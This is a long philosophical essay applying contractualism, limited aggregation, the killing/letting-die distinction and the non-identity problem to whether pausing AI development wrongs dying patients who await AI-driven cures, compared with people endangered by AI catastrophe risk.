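Under Voorhoeve's test, which Curran calls the Sacrifice Test, a person's claim is strong enough to count against a stranger's greater claim if she may put her own first. You may save your own legs instead of a stranger's life, so the loss of your legs is relevant to the stranger's death. Headaches are irrelevant, however many people have them, because you may not let a stranger die to spare yourself one. In Voorhoeve (2017), *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, the test is whether we could sympathise with a person's wish to put her own claim first.

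In the worked example, on the ex ante measure, a pause that halves a 10% risk loses the patient 17.35 years and gains the young man 4.0, so her complaint is 4.3 times as strong as his. Under Steuwer's illustrative cut-off, a complaint stays relevant until the other side's is six times as strong. The young man's complaint therefore counts, as does the complaint of anyone with more than about 33 years left.

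Adding up the years people gain and lose favours the pause, whereas strict contractualism requires a launch on the same facts. At today's death rate, about 310 million people have between five and ten years left. Each would lose roughly 17.4 years from a pause, for a total of 5.4 billion. Perhaps half the world's people have at least 40 years left. They would gain at least 3.25 years each, for a total of more than 13 billion.

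If the pause instead halves a 1% risk, the young man gains 0.4 years and the patient loses 19.7. The young man's complaint is then irrelevant on any plausible cut-off, so it may not be added to other people's complaints, and the comparison favours launching. The table shows how large the present risk must be for his complaint to count, assuming that the pause halves the risk and the cures are certain.

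| His complaint counts unless hers is this many times as strong | Present risk above which it counts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 1 (strict pairwise comparison) | 30% |

Most of these thresholds are within the plausible range for the risk, 1% to 25%. Two people who agree about the danger and the cures could therefore disagree about a pause because they draw the line in different places. No argument for limited aggregation fixes the line precisely.

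### Is a 5% risk relevant to a near-certain death?

The cut-offs above compare years of life. In Voorhoeve's test, we compare the situations directly by asking whether a person may protect himself from a 5% risk of death when someone else will almost certainly die as a result.

Curran thinks small risks fail the test. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a dangerous road. Nobody else is near, and the child will probably die without help. If Harry crosses, there is a very small chance that a car he can't see will kill him. Most people would say he has to cross. She concludes that a complaint against a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to a complaint against a probable death, just as a complaint about a headache would be. She acknowledges that some people react differently to abstract versions, in which Harry must enter a death lottery to save the child, but she gives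 more weight to how we judge everyday risks.

A 5% risk is much larger than the one Harry takes. If one crossing in 20 were fatal, few people would blame him for staying on the pavement, though they would admire him if he crossed. The test therefore suggests that cutting the risk by five percentage points is relevant to the patient's death. In Curran's case of Arthur, who could pay for AI security research or save ten patients, the research would cut each person's risk by one in two million, which is plainly irrelevant on her test. A cut of one percentage point is harder to judge.

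Rethink Priorities would set a higher threshold for adding claims together. In one of its cases, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either her risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy would save half a life, but the essay says you should probably help Amy, because her claim is so much stronger than each of theirs. It allows adding claims when the risks are close, for example when 1,000 people each face a 49% chance of death.

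Still, the essay concedes that work on AI risk could take priority over bed nets even for a contractualist if the danger to people now alive is high enough and the work reduces it enough. Its reasons for doubt depend on the common assumption that such work cuts the risk by about one in 10,000. A pause that cut the risk by five percentage points would have 500 times that effect.

Harry's case also differs from the choice about a pause because Harry has to walk into danger himself, while the young man would only go without protection. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, stresses that the test is whether you must forgo a benefit, not whether you must impose a burden on yourself. So suppose the young man has a pill that would either remove a 5% chance of his dying or save a dying stranger. May he take it? I think a decent person might give it to the stranger, but we could sympathise with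 someone who didn't.

Lazar also rejects the assumption that relevance depends only on comparing people one by one. He thinks a person can have a duty to give up more for a large enough group than for any one of its members. For example, you might have to let yourself lose both legs if that would spare many others the loss of one leg each. In the AI case, the question is whether the patient would have to forgo her cure to spare billions of people a 5% risk of death. If so, then on his view she would have no claim, and the pause would not wrong her. Lazar leaves open whether anyone can have a duty to give up her life to save other people's legs, so he might leave this open too.

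### Risk and the order of discounting

Lazar is mainly concerned with how small risks accumulate. In his example, it is permissible to drive to a shop for popcorn and chocolate despite a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. If enough people make enough of these trips, somebody will die so that others can have snacks. A rule against trading lives for trivial benefits then seems to fail in the long run, even though each driver follows it. Repeated AI releases raise the same worry.

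Joe Horton argued in 2017 that minimizing the strongest complaint gives implausible answers in risky cases, whether complaints are measured ex ante or ex post. Limited aggregation shares part of this problem, because its supporters have to decide when to discount for probability and when to test for relevance. In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2021) argues that none of the obvious procedures for doing this works when complaints are measured ex post.

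He first considers a version on which we count only the claim of whoever would be worst off, discounted by the chance that anyone is harmed. This version fails when risks are correlated. If there is a small chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one does, we would count only one heavily discounted death, which enough sore throats could outweigh no matter how many people would die.

So Steuwer turns to the claims people would have in each possible state of the world. In his main example, we can spend money on rescuing Anne, a miner trapped underground, or on curing a large number of sore throats. If she is certainly alive, limited aggregation tells us to rescue her. But suppose there is a very small chance she has just died. In that state of the world she has no claim, so nothing makes the sore throats irrelevant. If we test for relevance within each state and then add up the discounted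 claims, enough sore throats will outweigh Anne's life, although she is almost certainly alive. Real rescues always involve some such chance, so limited aggregation would almost never protect anyone.

The alternative is to compare claims across states of the world. If Anne is almost certainly dead, and the money could instead relieve many people of moderate chronic pain, her claim in the one unlikely state where she is alive makes all of theirs irrelevant. We then have to attempt the rescue, however unlikely it is to succeed.

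Discounting before testing for relevance avoids that result, but it causes a problem when nobody knows who is in danger. Imagine that a ship with 10,000 people aboard is sinking. At most one of them is still alive, and there is a 50% chance that nobody is. Each passenger's claim is then discounted to one 20,000th of a death, which may be too weak to count against small benefits for a large group. If we knew who the possible survivor was, her claim would be worth half a death, and we would attempt a rescue. Yet supporters of the ex post measure adopt it largely because they think it shouldn't matter whether the person at risk can be identified.

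They could group the 10,000 possibilities together as "someone on the ship is alive". Steuwer replies that this fails when the passengers face different harms. If one faces the loss of a limb, another paraplegia and a third death, the possibilities differ in morally important ways, so we can't treat them as one.

The choice about AI runs into each of these difficulties:

- If relevance depends only on the claims within one state of the world, then in the state where AI is safe, every small convenience it would have brought forward counts against the pause.
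- If a claim can be irrelevant because of a state that will probably never occur, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is enough to dismiss everyone whom a delay would leave in moderate pain.
- If we discount before testing for relevance, patients whom nobody can yet identify almost vanish, because each possible list of victims is extremely unlikely. The catastrophe victims don't vanish, because the same event would kill them all.

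Grouping the unidentified patients together wouldn't help, because they won't all lose the same thing. A cure might give one of them three more years of life and another 50.

Steuwer takes the dilemma to support combining limited aggregation with the ex ante measure. On that view, the calculation with the young man and the patient is the right kind, but it again faces Rüger's objection that prospects understate the complaints of people who don't yet know they are ill. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, suggests that using one model of risk for every case is a mistake. He would use the ex ante measure where people's claims don't really conflict, because those who might lose have a duty to waive their claims for others. A pause would meet that condition only if the patient had a duty to give up her cure.

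### The volcano and the patient

Refusing to add seems worst when a disaster threatens a whole city. In Curran's case Natural Disaster, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below it. An expensive engineering project would protect them. The same money could instead save Donald, a patient in a faraway city who will otherwise die. In expectation the project saves

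10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 lives

But for a resident with 40 years left, it is worth only about a week of expected life, while Donald stands to lose nearly everything. Because the risk is correlated across residents, the ex post measure doesn't strengthen their complaints. A strict contractualist therefore has to save Donald and leave the city unprotected. Curran finds this hard to accept, because governments seem obliged to prepare for disasters even when the money could have saved a patient.

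She replies that we should judge whole programmes of prevention. One project will probably save nobody, but a government that protects many places against many disasters can expect to save lives somewhere. Suppose 6,000 cities each faced an independent 0.05% risk of a volcanic eruption, and protecting each city meant losing one patient like Donald. There would be a 95% chance of at least one eruption. The government could then tell the patients that, if it had treated them, millions of people would almost certainly have died. Since either choice would almost certainly lead to deaths, the government could use the numbers to break the tie and save ten million residents rather than 6,000 patients.

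Curran sees two weaknesses in this reply. The first is that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint of death discounted by 30% is still weaker than a patient's complaint of certain death. She suggests that contractualists could accept limited aggregation to address this. The second is that a useless project can pass as part of a useful programme. If a programme is justified as a whole, adding a worthless project leaves it justified, so long as the extra cost doesn't create equally serious complaints. In the same way, a pause that achieved nothing might look justified because a government had bundled it with good safety testing.

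Her other reply is about individual projects. We know that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work. They have a small chance of saving lives in a given year mainly because disasters are rare, so over a long enough period we can expect them to save someone. She thinks most attempts to protect the far future are different, because we don't know whether they would work even if the danger were real. A pause seems to have the same problem, at least until someone shows that developers can use the extra time to make AI safer.

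Can the appeal to programmes justify protection against a catastrophe that happens at most once? Curran allows that a programme may consist of several measures against the same risk, like buying many tickets in one lottery, so the lack of repetition isn't fatal in itself. Suppose each of Häggström's 35 AI releases carries an independent 2% risk, and a short delay before each one halves it. A single delay lowers the risk by one point. Together they lower the chance of catastrophe from 51% to 30%, which gives everyone a far stronger complaint against going without them. (The delays also add up for the woman, so her complaint has to cover the whole programme too.)

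However, a programme can't be more likely to prevent a catastrophe than the catastrophe was to happen. If volcanoes threaten thousands of cities, the chance that prevention saves someone can approach 100%, but if the total risk from AI is 10%, even a perfect programme has only a 10% chance of saving anyone. At that risk, the government could not truthfully tell the woman that people would almost certainly have died if it had let her have the cure. Yudkowsky and Soares could tell her that, because they think catastrophe is almost certain, but at any risk between 1% and 25% those deaths would be far from certain.

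Combining AI with other dangers doesn't solve the problem. To have a 95% chance of preventing at least one disaster, a government would need 59 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of preventing one. There may be enough floods and earthquakes to reach that number, but then the measures against them would justify the programme without justifying the pause itself.

Barbara Fried would expect the reply to fail here. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Her first criticism applies fairly well to limited aggregation, which openly adds complaints together once they pass a threshold. But contractualists may have to accept limited aggregation if they want to protect people from a 10% risk.

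## Whether delaying a cure wrongs a patient as endangering someone does

Every comparison so far has counted a lost year of life the same however someone loses it, but most people don't judge losses that way. Drowning a swimmer is worse than letting one drown, although the swimmer loses the same years in both cases. Contractualists can allow for this, because Scanlon lets a complaint rest on more than lost wellbeing. So if AI kills the healthy man, his complaint may be stronger than it would be if only lost years counted. How it compares with the woman's complaint depends on what a pause does to her.

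### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

Kamm has tried to explain why letting someone die is less bad than killing her. Someone you let die loses only the life she would have had with your help, while someone you kill loses life she would have had without you. A scientist who retires a year before he would have found a cure takes nothing from the patient that she would have had without him, but a developer whose AI kills the man takes forty years he would have had if the developer had never existed.

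A government that stops the developer is harder to classify. The woman dies of her disease, as she would if someone merely let her die. But she loses a cure that she would have received from the developer without the government's help, so by Kamm's test, a pause lacks the feature that makes letting die less bad. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is a third category, separate from killing and letting die.

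Jeff McMahan discusses similar cases in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net under him. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the first man die. McMahan thinks it matters who provided the aid, whether it was already working, and whether it needed more effort from that person.

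On this view, a company that delays its own model resembles the firefighter, because the help it withholds is its own. A government that imposes a pause interferes with someone else's help, as the enemy does. But nobody has found the woman's cure, so there is no net under her yet, and the pause is more like locking the fire engine in the station. Switching off an AI system that was already guiding a patient's treatment would be closer to pulling the net away.

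| What someone does | Who may die | Would they have lived without that agent's help? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a dangerous system | The man | Yes | Killing, or risking it |
| A government lets the developer release it | The man | No, he needed its protection | Failing to protect |
| A government stops the developer | The woman | Yes, if the cure would have come in time | Preventing a rescue |
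| A company delays its own model | The woman | No | Letting die |
| A scientist retires early | The woman | No | Letting die |

The second row is awkward for supporters of a pause. A government that lets AI development proceed fails to stop companies from endangering the man, but doesn't itself endanger him. A government that pauses AI actively blocks the woman's cure. If we judge only what governments do, she seems to have the more serious kind of complaint.

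But governments have a special duty to stop people from killing each other. A police officer who watches a stabbing can't excuse himself by saying that he only allowed it. Contractualists also have to judge the developer's conduct, and if releasing the system would wrong the man, a government that stops the release is preventing a wrong. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore still favours the man, though by less than it first appears to.

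### The surgeon with a gun to his head

Two readers disagreed about this in the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper. The first, who wanted faster AI, wrote that if someone kept a cure from being developed before he died of cancer, they would have harmed him, even if they called it a forgone benefit. The second replied that nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, or an agency that refuses the scientist a grant, but people do sue a factory whose carcinogens gave them cancer.

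The first commenter then compared a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The gunman harms the patient, and so would a government that forcibly kept AI companies from speeding up medicine. Someone who chooses not to advance medicine is in a different position.

The second commenter agreed about the gunman but denied that force explains the harm. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms his patient without forcing anyone. Forcing a scientist to retire harms him, but the people his discoveries would have helped still can't sue.

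The first commenter didn't see why it mattered who could sue, since a death is bad whether or not a court would award damages for it. The second conceded that the patient suffers a harm but said that the disease, not the regulator, is responsible for it. The distinction matters because we expect a stronger justification from people who do harm than from people who fail to prevent it. When opponents of a pause call it harmful, they hold its supporters to the higher standard.

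Lawsuits are poor evidence here because courts usually want an identifiable victim and proof of what caused the loss, and most victims of delay could offer neither. The forced retirement case is more useful. It seems unlike the surgeon's case largely because the scientist might never have found anything. If he were stopped at gunpoint while carrying the finished drug to the patient's bedside, that would look just like stopping the surgeon. So the two original cases differ mainly in how certain and how close the rescue is. The earlier calculations already discount the woman's complaint for the chance that no cure comes, so dismissing her complaint because of that chance would count it twice.

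The gun analogy leaves out anyone the surgeon might kill. Another reply in the discussion pointed out that the analogy assumes the cure would not seriously harm other people. The first commenter admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

### A claim to something nobody has made

Even if the woman can have a claim to a cure that doesn't exist, she has no claim that any particular scientist must find it for her. The second commenter thought people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless they have already paid for it through public funds. Few people would say that a biologist wrongs future patients by becoming a teacher.

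Her complaint against a pause needs only the weaker claim that the government should not stop people who are willing to look for the cure. Someone can have that kind of claim before the help exists. If a village has no well and a neighbour offers to dig one, an official who forbids the digging without a good reason wrongs the villagers, even though they had no right to make the neighbour dig.

Potential patients may also favor delay. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* is an essay by a woman with a genetic mutation whose carriers have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed at 45. The daughter still hopes for delays, partly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. She can waive her own complaint, but not the complaint of a patient who disagrees with her.

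### Rescues that endanger other people

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined five hospital patients whom doctors could save only by making a gas. Making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody could move. Foot thought the doctors mustn't make the gas. If a doctor started anyway and a guard stopped him, the guard would prevent a rescue, but he wouldn't wrong the five, because they had no claim to be saved in that way.

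The fumes case is a better model of an AI pause than the surgeon case. One large difference is that the fumes are certain to kill, while AI may kill nobody. People accept rescues that put others in a little danger. An ambulance speeding through traffic might hit a pedestrian, but we still think the patient has a claim to it, and the pedestrian may need an ambulance himself some day.

So a patient may demand a rescue even if it endangers third parties, as long as the danger is small enough. This makes it hard to reject the woman's complaint simply by saying that AI is a forbidden kind of rescue, because whether it is forbidden depends on how the man's complaint compares with hers, which is what we are trying to find out. It makes more sense to give the danger extra weight when comparing the two complaints.

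The surgery analogy avoids this problem because it involves only one person. When a critic said the analogy ignored what patients want, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that Bostrom's analysis could help the patient make it.

The purpose of accelerating AI matters too. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) lists faster medical progress, greater prosperity and much greater product variety among the benefits. A dying patient may be able to justify putting a stranger in some danger, but someone who wants more products to choose from can't. A pause that delayed only new products would need hardly any defence.

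### Dying patients and unapproved drugs

For decades, drug regulators have made patients wait for new drugs, and critics have argued that some die as a result. If a hypothetical drug would save 10,000 people a year and a regulator takes a year longer than necessary to approve it, about 10,000 people die who could have lived. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a gap that became known as the drug lag. The critics add that regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a dangerous drug know whom to blame, while a patient who dies waiting may never have heard of the drug that would have saved her.

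Waiting also saves people. Pfizer stopped a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib in more than 15,000 patients because those taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo. Trials of milrinone, a drug for severe heart failure, linked it to a 28% increase in deaths. Any count of the people slow approval kills has to subtract the people testing protects. With AI, the people to subtract are those a pause might save from a catastrophe, though unlike the patients, they may not have wanted what AI offered.

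The dispute reached an American appeals court in the Abigail Alliance's case against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Alliance was a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, named after Abigail Burroughs, a young woman who had died of cancer. The patients had no approved treatments left and wanted to buy experimental drugs that had passed only the first phase of human testing.

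In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), Judge Thomas Griffith explained for the majority that the first phase of human testing usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly checks whether a drug is safe enough to test further. Later phases involve hundreds or thousands. According to the Alliance, human testing took nearly seven years for the average drug, which amounted to "a death sentence" for its members. The FDA allowed some patients to get drugs early, but manufacturers could recover only their costs, and the Alliance said this kept many manufacturers from taking part.

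The FDA turned down the Alliance's proposal in 2003. It said that most experimental cancer drugs were potentially lethal and that the plan gave "almost total weight to the goal of early availability". The Alliance then sued, arguing that the Constitution gave its members a right to the drugs. A district judge rejected the claim. In 2006 a three-judge appeals panel accepted it two to one, as the Los Angeles Times' *Court denies test drugs to dying patients* recounts. In August 2007 the full appeals court reversed that decision eight to two.

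Griffith's opinion held that no such right was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", which is the test American courts use for fundamental rights that the Constitution doesn't mention. He traced drug regulation to a Virginia law of 1736. Without a fundamental right at stake, the government needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs was enough. He added that the patients could still take their case to Congress and the FDA.

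The judges also disagreed about the law on preventing rescues. Under a long-standing rule, a person who intentionally stops someone from giving another "aid necessary to his bodily security" is liable for the result unless he had a privilege to do so. In her dissent, Judge Judith Rogers cited a case in which a court found a deputy sheriff at fault for interfering with efforts to save a drowning boy. She also cited an 1889 Maryland opinion that said a husband couldn't deny his wife a cancer operation merely because it would bring only temporary relief. She thought the FDA was doing something similar by keeping dying patients from the only treatments they had left.

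Griffith replied that aid can't be necessary if nobody has shown that it works. Only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter human trials win approval. Rogers thought this confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. If a car is heading towards a cliff, the driver needs to press the brake, even though he can't know whether the car will stop in time.

Rogers has the stronger argument. For a contractualist, a 5% chance of ten more years is worth about six months to the patient, so a patient denied that chance has a complaint, though a much weaker one than if they had been denied ten certain years. The majority's historical test has no place in contractualism, because a long history of drug regulation doesn't show that a dying patient should accept the regulations.

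Yet her argument doesn't carry over to AI. The Alliance stressed that its members were willing to take risks, and those risks were mostly their own. A woman who wants AI to cure her can't accept the danger of a catastrophe on behalf of everyone else. In one of the old necessity cases that Rogers cited, an English court held in 1609 that people could throw someone else's property overboard to save the passengers of a boat, but it didn't say they could throw a person overboard. Somebody could therefore support both the Abigail Alliance and an AI pause without contradiction, because a government that pauses AI wouldn't have to defend protecting patients from a danger they had chosen, as the FDA did.

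Congress later gave patients like Abigail part of what the Alliance wanted. Since 2018 the Right to Try Act has let people with life-threatening illnesses ask companies for drugs that have passed the first phase of testing, though the companies may refuse.

### Lockdowns

COVID-19 restrictions are closer to a pause in one respect, because governments restricted some people to protect others. Stephen John and Emma Curran analyse these restrictions from a contractualist perspective in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* (2022). They reject cost-benefit analysis partly because it adds up trivial losses, such as going without a café coffee. They also object that it ignores the difference between the victims of a disease and its vectors, the people who may pass it on.

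John and Curran draw on the ethics of self-defence. If someone threatens your life, even innocently, you may usually impose some burden on him to protect yourself. They conclude that there is a strong presumption for a strict lockdown for everyone. They then ask whether some other policy could be justified to everyone it affects, paying particular attention to the people the restrictions hit hardest. As the "cancer" in their title suggests, lockdowns could put lives at risk as well as save them.

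An AI developer is in some ways like a vector, since his activity may kill people who have nothing to do with it. On this approach, his losses from a pause would count for little against their lives, and the default would be to restrict him. The woman, however, is like a patient whose hospital cancels her cancer treatment because of a lockdown. She threatens nobody, so the argument from self-defence doesn't explain why she should bear the burden, and her complaint still has to be compared with the man's.

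The analogy with a lockdown has limits. Health officials knew that the virus was killing people, even if they couldn't tell who was carrying it, while nobody knows whether the AI systems in question would kill anyone. A lockdown also restricted nearly everyone, and nearly anyone could catch or spread the virus. A pause directly restricts only a few companies, and the people it harms most are patients who have no control over what those companies do.

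John and Curran's method suggests what each side should have to justify. Supporters of a pause need to show that no less burdensome policy, especially one that spared the patients, would protect people as well. Opponents of a pause can't win by listing everything else that AI might provide.

### How much the difference can outweigh

To work out how much extra weight the man's complaint would need, let w be the weight of a year someone loses by being endangered, relative to a year someone loses because a government prevents a rescue. If w is 1, how the year is lost makes no difference.

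Kamm's test suggests that the weight should apply only to years a person would have had without AI. In the worked example, a five-year pause halves a 10% risk, and AI's cures add 20 years to each life. An immediate launch costs the young man 4 expected years. Three of them come from the life he would have had anyway, and one comes from the cures. The patient with eight years left loses 18 expected years of treatment because of the pause, but it also saves her 0.65 years that she would otherwise lose to the danger of AI. Their complaints are equal when

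3w + 1 = 18 − 0.65w

which gives a w of about 4.7. The table repeats the calculation for other risks. In each row the pause halves the risk.

| Risk now | Weight needed if the cures are certain | Weight needed if the cures are 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 27 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1.4 | None |

"None" means that the young man already has the stronger complaint.

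A case close to one of Foot's gives some idea of the right value of w, which no philosopher has established. An ambulance driver can reach a dying patient in time only by squeezing past a man who is stuck on a narrow road, and a police officer can stop the driver. Most people would probably want the officer to stop the driver if squeezing past had a one-in-20 chance of killing the man, but to let the driver through if the chance were one in 10,000. At one in 200, they might well disagree with each other.

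The first and last of these chances match two rows of the table. Halving a 10% risk removes a one-in-20 chance of death for each person, and halving a 1% risk removes a one-in-200 chance. So a weight of about five seems defensible, even against a patient whom the government is actively keeping from a rescue. A weight of 50 would be much harder to defend, because it would let the officer condemn the patient to spare the other man a small danger, when she could reasonably say that she was losing almost everything.

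A complaint about being endangered could therefore outweigh a complaint about a delayed cure that is roughly five times as large. That weight is enough to justify a pause that halves a 10% risk, even if the cures are certain, but not one that halves a 1% risk. If the cures would add 1,400 years of life and every year counts fully, the weight would have to be about 330 even at a 10% risk.

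## Whether people not yet born have complaints

The complaints so far have all belonged to people now alive, but the best-known argument for accepting delay is about people not yet born. If AI kills everyone, nobody will ever be born again. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who think this is by far the worst thing about human extinction, worse than billions of painful deaths.

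The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people are at stake. If humanity survived for another ten million years with a constant population and an average lifetime of 100 years, 500 trillion more people could live. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points would then save, in expectation,

500,000,000,000,000 × 0.05 = 25 trillion lives

compared with 410 million if we count only the living. To outweigh the delay's maximum of about 310 million deaths, a five-year pause would have to cut the risk by 3.8 percentage points if only living people count, but by less than one in a million if future generations count too. So Bostrom's decision to count only existing people makes the test for a pause about 60,000 times as hard to pass.

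A strict contractualist can't add those lives together, but perhaps each of those people has a complaint of their own.

### People who would never exist

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to people already alive, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because nobody can wrong a person who never exists and the loss of civilization is not a personal reason.

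*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) sets out Finneron-Burns's argument and then disputes it. She says that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account. She argues that if we decide not to create a person, nobody exists to bear a burden from that decision, and that existence isn't one of a person's interests, since people must exist before they can have any. She also worries, on practical grounds, that if possible people could object to not existing, nearly everything we do would be wrong, because our most ordinary activities affect which people come to exist.

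On her account, extinction isn't always wrong. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If it used good arguments and nobody alive suffered from the decision, a contractualist would have no objection. An AI that killed everyone would wrong the eight billion people it killed, but nobody else.

Beard and Kaczmarek start from Derek Parfit's late idea that coming into existence can be good for someone without being *better* for her than never existing. They ask why, if we don't create her, we shouldn't owe her a justification for failing to do something that would have been good for her. They also point out that a person whose life is worse than nothing can object to having been created. The quality of a life can therefore matter to the person who lives it even when the only alternative was never to exist.

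But the person with the terrible life exists and can object, while someone who is never born will never exist to be told why. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments don't force a contractualist to agree, and claim only that contractualism doesn't rule out their view. They answer the practical worry by treating claims to existence as a separate kind of claim, which could rank below the claims of people who exist anyway.

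### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct, in which people suffer and die, from the later state of being extinct, in which nobody is left. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process. On further-loss views the state is bad as well, because of all the happiness, art and science that will never exist. (Pro-extinctionists think the state would be better than humanity's survival, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.)

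The first two views disagree about how bad it is to kill the last survivors. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing 100% was much greater than that between killing nobody and killing 99%. For an equivalence theorist, the last 1% of deaths is as bad as any other 1%. Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, classes Scanlon's contractualism as one too. But a strict contractualist goes further than other equivalence theorists, holding that extra deaths, however many, don't strengthen anyone's complaint.

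Going extinct could still hurt people in ways that other disasters don't. People often comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and Torres notes that they would lose this comfort if humanity were going extinct. Torres also cites Samuel Scheffler, who argues that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would become emotionally detached from much of what gives their lives value. A contractualist can count this trauma because somebody suffers it.

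But people feel this despair only if they have some warning. An AI that killed everyone overnight would cause none and leave nobody to grieve. Patients who die during a pause often know for months that they are dying, and they leave families behind. Counting trauma could therefore strengthen the complaints against a pause as much as the complaints against AI.

### Humanity's survival as a value

Frick, who defended the risky vaccine, offers another explanation of why extinction is bad. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. Frick prefers the second, which is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to try to sustain it.

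These reasons can support different goals. Someone who accepts only Frick's second reason wants humanity to continue but needn't want trillions of people. Similarly, someone who loves a language for its own sake wants it to survive but needn't want as many speakers as possible.

Frick supports his rejection of the first reason with an example from the philosopher John Broome. When a government makes roads safer, the descendants of the people it saves will eventually enjoy far more wellbeing than those people will. Yet we routinely ignore these descendants when we judge the value of road safety. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we may ignore them because we know so little about how their lives will go. If descendants did count, they would also count on the patients' side, because a woman saved by a cure at thirty may later have children.

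The value of humanity lies outside what people owe to each other, so it gives the healthy man no complaint. A government could still admit that the woman has the strongest complaint and pause AI anyway, on the grounds that humanity's survival matters more. This would be a reason for the pause, but hardly a justification *to her*, since she would lose her life for something that no person could claim from her. It is also unclear how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to override her complaint.

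Philosophers also disagree about what has to survive. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that they use the word "humanity" in many different ways. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligence that had killed every human being. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if they matter morally at least as much as we do. On these definitions, humanity might survive an AI catastrophe, and Frick's value would then give us little reason to prevent one. The man's own complaint doesn't depend on the definition, because he would be dead in any case.

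### A pause changes who is born

Many people will be born whatever governments decide about AI, but they will be different people under each policy, so it is hard to say that they can have ordinary complaints about the policy chosen. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. A pause in AI would change which jobs people took, where they lived and whom they met, and even couples who met anyway would conceive at different times. After a few years, hardly any of the children being born would have been born without the pause.

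Suppose Maya is born in 2040, after a pause, and dies at ten of a disease whose cure arrives two years later. Without the pause, doctors would have had the cure in time, but Maya would never have been born. If her ten years were worth living, the pause didn't make her worse off, so she seems to have no complaint against it.

Now suppose that governments don't pause AI, Leo is born in 2040, and AI kills him at ten. With a pause he would never have been born, so he seems to have no complaint against the decision to proceed. The non-identity problem therefore removes people from both sides of the comparison, leaving only those now alive, those already conceived, and perhaps some children conceived soon after the decision.

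People not yet born lose only their complaints about the original decision. If a company releases the system that kills Leo in 2050, he has a full complaint against the release, because he already exists and would have lived if the company had held the system back. Maya likewise has a complaint if a government extends the pause in 2045 and this delays her cure. A government that pauses AI for decades will have to justify each extension to people who weren't alive when the pause began.

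### Duties to whoever turns up

Rahul Kumar thinks contractualists can avoid the non-identity problem by considering types of person. What we owe someone depends on the position she occupies, and we can wrong whoever comes to occupy it. A landlord, for example, owes safe wiring to whoever becomes his tenant. If he skips the repairs and a tenant moves in only because the rent is lower as a result, she can still object when the wiring catches fire, even though she would have lived elsewhere if he had made them.

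Kumar's approach would restore both Leo's and Maya's complaints. People today would owe reasonable precautions to whoever is ten years old in 2050, and that child could object to inheriting a dangerous AI or an untreated disease. This matters most if the danger is slow to appear, for example if a system seems safe for twenty years before it harms people.

This argument gives less support to complaints from the trillions who would never exist, because if humanity went extinct in 2030, there would be no ten-year-olds in 2050. Kumar also holds that we can wrong someone without harming her, as a drunk driver might wrong a pedestrian he narrowly misses. Beard and Kaczmarek report an argument that we could similarly wrong someone who never comes to exist. Finneron-Burns replies that an actual person must be able to occupy a position, and that occupying one doesn't give anyone an interest in existing.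 This reply seems right, because the pedestrian is a real person whom the driver put in danger.

Even if possible people did have claims, the claims would be fairly weak. Take the worked example again, in which a pause cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. Count whoever is born in 2060 as a single person, and suppose that she would live for 100 years in a world where AI hadn't killed everyone. Her expected years are

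Launch now: 0.90 × 100 = 90

Pause first: 0.95 × 100 = 95

She gains five years from the pause, while the patient with eight years left loses 17.35 years. The patient's complaint is still stronger, even before we rank claims to existence below other claims. Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and grants future people ordinary complaints, but also finds those complaints weak when an intervention barely changes each person's risk.

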